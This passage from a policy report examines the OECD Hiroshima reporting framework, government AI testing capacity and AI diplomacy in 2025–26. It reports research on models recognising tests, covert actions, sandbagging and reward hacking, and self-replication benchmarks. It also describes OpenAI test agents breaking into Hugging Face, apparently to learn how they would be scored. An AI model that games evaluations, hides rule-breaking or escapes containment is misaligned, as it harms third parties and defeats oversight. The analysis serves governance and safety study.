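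| Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 | 35 | 13 (37%) | 8 (23%) | 7 (20%) |

The figures for wider Europe are the same as for the EU-27, because no organisation listed under the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Norway has published a report. In the *International AI Safety Report*, by contrast, the British contribution accounts for most of the European share. Google DeepMind, which counted as British there, has no separate entry in the Hiroshima framework, and its parent company reports from the United States.

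The EU's share more than doubled in 2026, almost entirely because of France. Of the 31 organisations whose reports appeared in October, 15 were reporting for the first time. Nine of those were French, and another was the advertising company Criteo, listed under Luxembourg. The timing suggests that many of them joined because of publicity around the French presidency.

None of these newcomers is a leading developer of frontier AI. They include RATP, which runs much of the Paris public transport system; Jus Mundi, a legal research company; and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Their reports may be useful to other companies that buy or adapt AI systems, but a government can learn little from them about the most capable models.

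For that, the framework depends on a handful of American companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Amazon reported in October 2025 and promised to use the new version, but had not done so by the end of November 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have never reported, although Mistral was among the companies that promised in May to do so. Mistral, a French company and the EU's best-known developer, was also not among the reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report*. Chinese developers are not eligible for the framework.

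Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed a new report by the end of November 2026. Two of the Japanese ones, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had last reported more than 19 months earlier. The OECD's list still showed the old reports, which is sensible as a record but may suggest that more companies are taking part than are.

### What the OECD found in the reports

The OECD published its first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It covered 20 organisations. The OECD says on its web page about the framework that the analysis covered 25 reports, but five of those came out after the analysis did.

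The most useful findings in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* concern differences between organisations. Larger technology companies tended to consider risks to society as a whole and had more advanced evaluation methods, while smaller ones concentrated on their own applications. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Companies selling to consumers often published information about their models, whereas those selling to businesses disclosed it mostly in contracts. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks.

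These findings describe what organisations claim to do, but the OECD (2025) announced in its press release that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The reports alone cannot support that statement, because nobody measured whether any system had become more robust. A delegate who quoted the press release would be presenting the companies' descriptions of themselves as an OECD finding.

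The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 so that it could include them in its next analysis, but has since announced that it will use reports submitted by 15 January 2027. Meanwhile, its staff have begun to publish short articles about the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

The second article, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026), covers AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents, and 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data and memory it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

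The last figure is more informative. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused harm because of what they could reach from their test environment, which an assessment of the model alone might easily miss. Fewer than a third of organisations claim to assess the whole system, and the true share is probably no higher, since companies have little reason to hide a good practice. Self-reports are therefore better evidence of gaps than of strengths. For example, the 20 organisations that say they look for risks from agents may do so thoroughly or hardly at all.

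### What outside reviewers found

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the 25 reports from 2025, surveyed people in the field and interviewed some of the people who designed or used the framework. The 110 survey responses came through mailing lists, social media and similar channels, so they may not be representative.

The reports varied so much that they were often impossible to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined this with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about its models. About a third linked extensively to other documents, some to add detail and others instead of answering.

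A report's length was a poor guide to how much a government could learn from it about frontier AI. In their appendix, Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at 10 pages, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. The Canadian company TELUS Digital filed 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

Bogen and colleagues found a more serious problem in the answers. Companies described testing programmes and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones, even though they had the staff to give more.

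The questions were partly responsible, because many covered only whether an organisation did something, not how, so a company could answer correctly and reveal almost nothing. Bogen and colleagues recommended examples of good answers, a minimum level of detail, and more figures. They also wanted each report to show which parts an independent auditor had checked, who the auditor was and what they had found. This last proposal would help governments most, because it would separate verified statements from self-description without requiring the OECD to test anything.

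The reviewers were otherwise rather favourable to the framework and considered it a potentially important advance in international governance. The review discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one of its authors had moved to Amazon's cloud company by the time it came out. Such connections would make criticism of this kind less likely, so there is little reason to discount it.

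Low participation also raised doubts about the framework. Of the seventeen organisations that had helped to design it as members of a task force, fewer than half submitted a report. If organisations that know the framework well do not think reporting is worth the effort, the benefits to them are probably small or the risks of disclosure too great.

CAIDP welcomed the first reports in 2025 but objected to the voluntary approach itself. It argued that voluntary commitments cannot provide the legal clarity that human rights require, and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. More detailed questions would not address this objection, because a company could still decline to answer them.

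### The case for voluntary reports

The OECD can reply that a framework with compulsory audits would have attracted far fewer organisations, and perhaps none of the leading American developers. It cannot compel companies to take part, so it has to offer them something they want.

One benefit of reporting is that companies learn from one another, and sometimes about their own practices. Several organisations told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, whose motives for reporting varied. Both sources rely on organisations that chose to take part, so they probably overstate the benefits. But the benefits are plausible, especially for a small company that has never written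 down how it manages AI risk.

Participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that a company that admitted a weakness would score worse than one that concealed it. This objection is reasonable when nobody checks the answers. But without a ranking, the OECD can't use the method that worked with PISA, where governments could not ignore the results because everyone could see who had done badly. PISA could rank countries because pupils sat the same test, whereas companies in the Hiroshima framework write their own answers, so ranking them would mostly reward good writing.

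The other argument is interoperability, meaning that an organisation can use the same information to satisfy several sets of rules. In the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter of the French AI safety centre CeSIA compare the second version of the questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They report that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% show strong or partial alignment, which is a little under half of all the questions.

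A company that has prepared documents for EU regulators could therefore reuse many of them in its Hiroshima report. The public would also gain, because the OECD publishes every report, while companies can give regulators documents that nobody else sees. However, a Hiroshima report does not show that a company has complied with EU law, and the OECD states that taking part is not equivalent to meeting the requirements of other frameworks.

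Shared questions may also help governments coordinate. If officials in Tokyo, Ottawa and Paris all ask how a company tests a model before release, they can later agree more easily on what a good answer looks like. So far, there is little sign that governments use the reports this way. Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies would benefit from a clearer idea of whether and how policymakers use the reports.

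### Japan's initiative and Europe's part in it

Japan has the strongest claim to the Hiroshima process, which it launched during its G7 presidency and has promoted ever since. In May 2024 it founded the Friends Group, whose members support the process but need not belong to the G7. By March 2026 the group had 66 countries and regions and had held both of its in-person meetings in Tokyo. Japanese companies filed more of the reports in 2025 than companies from any other country. The OECD presented the framework in New Delhi in February 2026, during the week of the AI summit there. Its partners for the event were Japan's communications ministry, Infosys and Microsoft, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, and no European government was among the hosts.

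Europeans contributed most to turning the code into a procedure. Under Italy's presidency, the G7 gave the OECD its task and supervised the draft, and the pilot took place. A December 2025 declaration by the G7's digital ministers, quoted by CAIDP, describes the framework as "developed under Italy's 2024 Presidency". Citation in an agreed text is one sign of diplomatic standing, although G7 declarations thank earlier presidencies out of courtesy. France then provided the occasion for both launches and, in 2026, more participants than any other country.

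The case for Italy has limits. The G7 had agreed on the code before Italy took over the rotating presidency, and another government in the chair might well have asked the OECD for something similar. Italy's officials did get seven governments and the EU to accept a common set of questions within a year, but that took diplomacy more than scientific expertise.

EU law may have had a more lasting influence than either presidency. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, an article for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that organisations emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. The OECD's analysis also mentions the AI Act among the frameworks that companies use to classify risks. Companies that want to sell in the EU have to pay attention to its rules, wherever they are based. But this influence comes from the size of the European market and would exist without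 the OECD.

The overlap CeSIA found does not show that the questionnaire copied EU rules. The G7 agreed on its code in October 2023, before the EU settled the final text of the AI Act, and European officials took part in both negotiations. Some of the similarity probably comes from shared ideas about risk management that predate both texts.

Europe can reasonably claim some credit for the framework's procedure and, since 2026, for its wider membership. It has much less control over the part that concerns frontier AI. The reports on the most capable models come from American companies, which decide what to disclose and can stop reporting at any time. If one stopped, Italy, France and the OECD could not use the framework to obtain the missing information.

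## What model testing provides and how far the reports depend on it

A government with its own testers can look for some of the information companies leave out of their reports, if it can get access to the model. Testing also matters to governments without testers, because much of the evidence in scientific assessments comes from developers or from people to whom developers have given access.

### What a testing team needs

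What testers can learn depends on their access to the model. Anyone can question a released model through its public interface, but its safeguards will block many dangerous requests. To find out what the model itself can do, testers need a version with the safeguards switched off, preferably weeks before release. For some questions, they also need to see the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its answer. Developers often hide this text from ordinary users or show only a summary.

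Testers need staff who understand the danger as well as the software. It takes a virologist, for example, to judge whether a model's advice on a laboratory procedure would work. To find out whether the advice makes a difference, researchers run an "uplift study", in which some participants attempt a task with AI and others with, say, only an internet connection. The researchers have to recruit and supervise the participants and score their work.

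Reasoning models perform better when they can use more computing power on a question, so a team that cuts a test short may underestimate what the model can do. The team also has to repeat each test, because a model may fail a task once and complete it on the next attempt.

Secure facilities keep AI agents away from other people's computers during a test and protect results that could help an attacker. Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers who study how AI could help with weapons may accidentally break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. These researchers therefore often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, which leaves some doubt about how far the results apply to real weapons.

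Finally, testers need skill at "elicitation", or drawing out a model's full ability. A model may do poorly because the tester gave it bad instructions or the wrong software tools. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the American non-profit Palisade Research, reported that a simple agent solved 95% of a set of hacking exercises for high-school students. Google DeepMind had earlier reported 29% on the same set. Palisade used newer models, which explains part of the difference, but an official who had seen only the earlier figure would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do.

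UK AISI needed most of these resources for *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running there. *RepliBench* divides this process into four steps: obtaining resources such as cloud computing, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The researchers built 20 groups of tasks and tested five models on them. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

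The five models could not reliably complete some essential steps, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks, and UK AISI concluded that they posed no credible threat of copying themselves. Dividing the problem into steps let officials see which obstacles remained and test the next models on them. The conclusion soon became outdated, as developers have replaced all of the models tested.

### What testers know that readers do not

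Bengio and colleagues report that evaluators of biological and chemical risks publish their results in varying detail and sometimes withhold them entirely because they are sensitive.

Testers may also learn of a danger earlier, although their advantage over people who read the developer's documents can be small. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons. A government that tested the model before release could have known this some weeks earlier, and one that read Anthropic's documents would have known on the day of release. One that relied on the *International AI Safety Report* had to wait at least until the first Key Update in October, so it could have avoided most of the delay by reading the documents.

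The larger advantage of testing is that a government can check what a developer claims. XBOW, a company that sells automated hacking software, announced in 2025 that GPT-5 performed about twice as well with XBOW's tools. Bengio and colleagues cite this as one sign that tests before release can miss some of a model's cyber capabilities. XBOW has a commercial reason to make the claim, and without testers who can try to reproduce it, a government has to decide which company to believe.

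In return for access, however, developers may set conditions on what testers can publish, and a government institute that depends on their goodwill has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Araujo and colleagues recorded the criticism that the first AI safety institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. When an institute stays silent, other governments cannot easily tell whether it found nothing or agreed not to disclose its findings.

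### British and EU capacity

The United Kingdom started earlier and with more money. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues listed £100 million for the British institute until 2030 and €46.5 million to set up the EU's AI Office. The AI Office's money also had to cover far more work, since only one of its units specialises in AI safety. The American institute had just $10 million and about a dozen staff at the time, so neither European body was poorly funded by government standards.

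By 2025, UK AISI reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission reported more than 125 staff at the AI Office, but that figure included lawyers, economists and administrators. The Commission also offered contracts worth about €9 million over three years for outside help with AI safety, including tests for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Both organisations may have grown since then, but the figures suggest that the British advantage is in the number of specialists who test models full-time, more than in total headcount.

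Member states add to the EU's capacity. In 2025, France brought several existing public bodies together as INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. They include Inria, the national cybersecurity agency and the national testing laboratory. Because France created no new organisation, its spending on frontier models is hard to separate from these bodies' other work. Araujo and colleagues had already listed the funding of France's earlier evaluation centre as unclear.

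UK AISI has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before release, but under voluntary agreements that the companies could decline to renew. Unlike UK AISI, the Commission has a legal power to obtain access to models, but it has much less experience of using unreleased ones.

The AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It has sent requests for information since these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but it does not appear to have announced an evaluation of any model. After the summer's incidents, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized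 Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), an entry in its online incident monitor, stated that the EU was investigating. AI software wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence of a formal investigation and no evidence that EU officials have tested the agents. It is also unclear whether the Commission can use this power on unreleased models, because many of the Act's duties apply when a company places a model on the EU market.

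### Four findings and where they came from

Tracing some of the best-known findings in the *International AI Safety Report* back to those who produced them shows how far the report depends on other people's tests.

One claim is that AI models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use. Bengio and colleagues cite five sources for this. Two are the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and a third is UK AISI's *RepliBench*. The other two show how much the kind of access matters.

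In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. They scored each model on how well it ranked tests above real conversations, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while a human comparison group scored 0.92. A well-equipped university could repeat this experiment through public interfaces.

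It could not repeat *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers read the chains of thought of OpenAI's o3 model and found passages about whether a task was a test. OpenAI does not normally show this text to outsiders, so the most vivid evidence for the finding exists only because the company allowed others to read it.

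The finding that developers could not rule out that their models might help novices develop biological weapons depends even more on companies. All five references that Bengio and colleagues cite for it are company documents: two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google.

Readers can easily verify that the companies announced additional safeguards, but the finding's claim about the models is much harder to check. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence, and Anthropic also reported no clear proof that its model had crossed the threshold. "Could not exclude" might describe a model that was close to dangerous or a test too weak to settle the matter. A reader cannot tell which without knowing more about the tests.

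Outside researchers have tested some of the underlying abilities. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), o3 did better than 94% of the experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. This supports the companies' concern, but answering questions about an experiment is easier than carrying one out.

The third finding, about a cybersecurity competition, probably contains a mistake. In a summary box, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which placed it in the top 5% of more than 400 mostly human teams. The box gives no reference. The main text attributes the 77% to the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, but all the finalists in that contest used AI systems, so the agent could not have been competing against mostly human teams.

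The ranking probably comes from another contest. *Evaluating AI Cyber Capabilities with Crowdsourced Elicitation* (2025), by Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, describes a competition in which the best AI teams finished in the top 5% against human teams. The summary box seems to have merged the two results. DARPA also appears to have announced the 77% as the combined score of all its finalists, not of one system. The organisers had themselves planted the vulnerabilities in the software.

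AI systems clearly did well in both contests, so the general conclusion that they are good at finding vulnerabilities still holds. But a diplomat who repeated the sentence in the box would be describing a result that probably never happened. A reader can discover this by checking the references, without a laboratory.

The fourth finding, on the length of software tasks, comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR timed human professionals on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI agents, and estimated the task length at which an agent would reach a given success rate. Bengio and colleagues report that agents succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person around half an hour, and that this length had doubled roughly every seven months.

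The choice of an 80% success rate greatly affects the task length, which is just over two hours at 50% in the same research. This longer figure probably explains the "multiple hours" in the report's press release. Even at 80%, an agent the report calls "reliable" could still fail one task in five. Governments that quote either figure are relying on one organisation's choice of tasks and its measurements of how long people need to complete them.

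No institution in the EU-27 led any of the tests behind the four findings. British organisations contributed to the finding about test recognition, and London-based Google DeepMind contributed to the one about weapons. The rest of the evidence is mainly American.

### The references on cyberattacks

Four findings are a small sample, so it helps to look at all the references for one subject. The section on cyberattacks in Bengio and colleagues' report cites 86 references for the first time. The table counts each reference once. It lists reports and web pages under the organisation that published them, and research papers under the first author's main institution. It assigns each organisation to the country of its head office, except that Google DeepMind again counts as British.

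| Producer | Total | United States | EU-27 | Wider Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Other companies | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Government bodies | 14 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Non-profit organisations | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Universities and research institutes | 32 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Unclear | 1 | – | – | – |
| *All references* | *86* | *49 (57%)* | *9 (10%)* | *24 (28%)* |

"AI developers" includes large technology companies that build their own general-purpose models, such as Microsoft and Amazon. "Other companies" are mostly cybersecurity firms. Some researchers have more than one affiliation, so someone else counting them might get slightly different totals, but one or two changes would not alter the pattern.

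Universities and research institutes produced more of the references than any other group, which should reassure readers worried that companies wrote the evidence. Many of these papers test publicly available models or review earlier research. Three references come from non-profits that specialise in evaluating models, two from Palisade and one from METR.

The EU-27's nine references include useful work but little government testing of frontier models. The four official documents come from the European Commission, the EU's diplomatic service, its cybersecurity agency and its defence agency. They cover observed threats, defence and research policy. UK AISI alone produced four documents, including an account of its model tests and a method for elicitation. It also led an experiment on "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data.

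Counting references understates how much the section depends on companies. One table, for example, uses quotations from 14 sources to assess whether AI has contributed to recent trends in cybercrime, and 11 of those sources are company documents. Cybersecurity firms see many attacks that nobody else sees, but they also sell protection against them.

Some claims would be almost impossible for an outsider to check. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. The records of what the attacker asked the models to do belong to Anthropic. Bengio and colleagues accurately attribute the figure to "one AI developer", but a minister who reads it in an international report may forget that it came from the company whose models were used.

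To alert readers to company evidence, the report puts an asterisk on references that come from a for-profit AI company or have a majority of authors who work for one. Of the 86 references on cyberattacks, 28 (33%) have an asterisk. The rule is clear but misses some connections to companies. The study by OpenAI and Apollo Research has no asterisk, although it examined OpenAI's models with OpenAI's help. Because the rule is based on authorship, readers can't tell from the asterisks whether the research required a developer's permission.

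### The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident

The UN scientific panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, is about the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel sees neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it is more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control.

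The panel did not discover the incident or have its own records of it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and a few days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, while METR and Redwood Research, another American non-profit, published separate investigations. The press release does not credit any of them, but they were the main investigations available when the panel wrote its brief.

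METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR could hardly have reached either finding without records from OpenAI. The independent evidence on the incident therefore depended on the company whose agents had caused it, except for what Hugging Face could see on its own systems.

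The panel added a framework for judging the evidence. Bengio said the incident combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The safety report he chairs had listed much the same three factors in February. The brief, which came out less than four weeks after the investigations, used them to connect the technical details to a question governments care about.

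However, the two bodies define loss of control differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio and colleagues also require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face incident fits the panel's definition much better than theirs, because OpenAI contained its agents. Two governments could therefore study the same investigation and disagree about whether control had been lost, each quoting a report that Bengio helped to lead.

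### What a synthesis can add

A good synthesis can establish things no single study shows, because its authors compare results, notice weak methods and identify questions nobody has studied. Defenders of scientific assessments can therefore fairly object that tracing each finding to its producer makes the synthesis look like mere copying.

Studies of whether AI helps novices acquire biological weapons have produced different results. Early studies by the American research organisation RAND and by OpenAI found little or no benefit. Anthropic later reported that participants with access to Claude Opus 4 produced much better plans for acquiring a weapon than participants with only the internet. A government that had read just one of these studies could have been far too relaxed about the danger or far too confident that it was real.

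Bengio and colleagues suggest why the findings differ. The earlier studies tested older models and had few participants, who may not have been typical of the people of concern. The newer study tested a stronger model without the usual safeguards. However, it was also small, and producing a written plan does not show that someone could build a weapon. They call for larger studies, a conclusion that none of the companies had to reach on its own.

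One AI system placed in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a contest for professionals. A company could honestly advertise the first result without mentioning the second, and a sceptic could do the reverse. Comparing the two shows that the system was good at easy exercises and that a single ranking is weak evidence of how useful it would be to a skilled attacker.

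Researchers can also reveal weak methods without any special access. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, led from Charles University in Prague, reviewed 255 papers on OpenAI's models. They found that researchers had entered about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks into ChatGPT, where OpenAI could use them to train later models. A model trained on the questions may score highly by remembering the answers.

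This is a European contribution from outside the main testing centres, and it affects how everyone should read published scores. The work required patience and a good understanding of research methods, but no secure laboratory. It could show only that OpenAI might have trained on the questions. Finding out whether it did would require inspecting the training data.

Identifying gaps in testing mainly helps those who decide what to study next. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers have tested chemical risks less than biological ones, and that most evaluations examine one AI tool at a time, although a real project might combine several. A research funder in Berlin or Stockholm could act on both points, but it would need testers to fill the gaps.

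### Why tests can mislead

Testing gives a government information that it cannot get by reading, but the information may be wrong. The most troubling problem is that models can recognise tests. If a model behaves well only in situations that look like tests, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding from the user that it had broken a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

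Models can also score lower than they should. In some experiments, models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions, which is known as "sandbagging". In others, models found loopholes that earned a good score without completing the task. When developers penalise such behaviour in training, the model may learn to avoid detection instead. Bengio and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed until a model is in use.

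Even without such behaviour, testers can more easily show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If one team fails to make a model write working attack software, another team with better tools may succeed a month later. A government that tells its allies a model is safe because its testers found nothing is therefore claiming more than the test supports.

Tests can also become too easy. In May 2026, METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure models that can do work that takes people more than 16 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to build because testers must pay professionals to spend days on each one for comparison. A testing institute therefore needs a steady budget to keep measuring the same ability.

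High scores may also fail to predict real-world performance, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". In one study, an agent wrote working code, but people had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it. The gap can also lead testers to underestimate danger when they run a model alone and it fails at a step that a human attacker working with it could easily complete.

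A more basic difficulty is that testing can itself cause harm. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped during an OpenAI evaluation and harmed another company, even though OpenAI had more staff, computing power and access than any government institute could expect. A government that wants to test such agents itself would have to show that it can contain them, and neighbouring countries would have good reason to ask how it would do so.

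## What governments relied on in the AI diplomacy of 2025 and 2026

Governments gain standing from tests or reports only if other governments take account of them. Seven diplomatic events between February 2025 and November 2026 may show whether they do. The useful facts about each event are who convened it, who took part, which evidence its text cites and what its supporters want. These facts show who gets invited and cited more reliably than they show who changes the outcome.

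### The summits in Paris and New Delhi

In January 2025, twelve days before France's AI Action Summit, the British government released the first full *International AI Safety Report* and called it "the global handbook on AI safety". In its press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology stressed that China, France and the United States were among the governments behind the report. Britain had commissioned the report and was using it to influence the summit.

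Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris on 10 and 11 February. Their final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canadian Prime Minister's Office, 2025), has a paragraph acknowledging earlier work by the UN, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the EU, the G20 and the G7, "including the Hiroshima AI Process". That paragraph does not name the *International AI Safety Report*. It lists organisations and agreements between states, and the report is neither, so the omission does not necessarily reflect a judgement on the science.

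The priorities in the same text are mostly about access, competition, jobs and sustainability. The word "safe" appears in a list of seven adjectives, between "ethical" and "secure".

Sixty-one countries, including China, France, Germany and India, signed the Paris summit's declaration on artificial intelligence, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Downing Street complained that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that Downing Street denied any link between the American refusal and its own.

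Britain had commissioned the report and wanted it to inform the summit, but rejected the summit's statement. Its complaint could be read as a demand that the summit take the risks more seriously, which would fit the report's contents. Britain and France had both supported the report from the start, yet sharing an assessment did not lead them to agree on a statement.

EU leaders used the summit to promote investment in AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion, and President Emmanuel Macron spoke of €109 billion for France.

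India hosted the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The second edition of the safety report and the OECD's event on the Hiroshima framework both came at about that time, so delegates could have drawn on them, but the timing is not evidence that they did.

### The French presidency of the G7

France chaired the G7 in 2026, which let it set the agenda and choose the guests. The digital ministers met in Paris at the end of May. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI* lists secure AI, openness, resilient digital services and children's online safety among the subjects they agreed on.

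The ministers agreed on protecting children, including through age checks and safer design. They disagreed about the environmental impact of computing, and the United States objected most. According to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection AI energy impact* (2026), the final text covers AI's energy impact only in terms of consumption. As chair, France could raise the subject, but it needed American consent for the wording.

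The leaders met in Évian from 15 to 17 June and adopted nine declarations. None of them mentioned the Hiroshima process, as Tanner and colleagues point out, although the OECD had launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire in Paris less than three weeks earlier. It is unclear whether France tried to include a reference. The omission at least shows that leaders may leave an OECD product out of their declarations even when the government hosting them also hosted its launch.

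The French government gave companies more prominence than reports. It invited executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Salesforce to a working lunch with the leaders, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. The talks on AI focused on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. A government that hopes to learn about unreleased models has an obvious reason to invite the companies that own them.

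### The UN dialogue in Geneva

The UN dialogue of 6 and 7 July relied on scientific assessment more openly than any other event, because the UN panel presented its preliminary report there. Speaking for the EU, Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission's digital department, called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

This is the clearest example of an EU representative appealing to consensus science in a negotiation, but Viola was asking for a scientific baseline rather than claiming credit for one. The United States, the government with the most influence over frontier developers, took part only at working level, sending a senior adviser from the White House science office.

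Some of the best evidence that assessments affected the debate comes from a private meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of talks among officials and experts, held on 23 July, two weeks after the dialogue. Participants thought that different international forums were converging on the same risks, partly because of the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report. Several also thought the panel had given the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building.

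The participants spoke anonymously, and people who attend such meetings are more likely than most officials to have read both reports. Others at the forum found the Geneva discussion abstract. The participants' observation is still plausible, because the two reports cover many of the same risks, from biological weapons to job losses.

Participants in the same forum valued scientific assessments, but they generally agreed that the world also needs independent evaluation beyond the work of AI safety institutes and more data on how people use AI in practice.

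A Chinese state research academy made the same request as European governments that week in Geneva, calling on organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. A European offer to organise shared testing would therefore have a Chinese competitor.

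### The Finnish and Norwegian call of 21 September

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched their appeal just before world leaders began speaking at the UN General Assembly in New York. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is less than a page long.

News reports gave different numbers of supporters, mainly because some counted leaders and others counted countries. The Finnish president's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

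Eight of the 20 countries (40%) are in the EU: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Three more, Iceland, Moldova and Norway, are elsewhere in Europe, for a European total of 11 (55%). The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

France, China, the United Kingdom and the United States were not on the 21 September list of countries supporting the call (Hindustan Times, 2026), but it remained open to new supporters. Macron led a separate initiative that week with Spain's prime minister to shield children from algorithms.

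The leaders based their appeal on recent events. They wrote that capable AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which fits the break-in at Hugging Face. They also cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives". They did not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, the UN panel or the OECD.

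The UN panel published its brief on the break-in the same day, so the drafters could hardly have cited it, but they could have cited the panel's July report or the February safety report. Their officials may well have read both, but the leaders apparently thought an incident and a warning from the industry would persuade other governments more.

All three of the leaders' requests involve testing or some other kind of checking:

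- Companies should accept mandatory tests before they release a model, and independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks".
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation".
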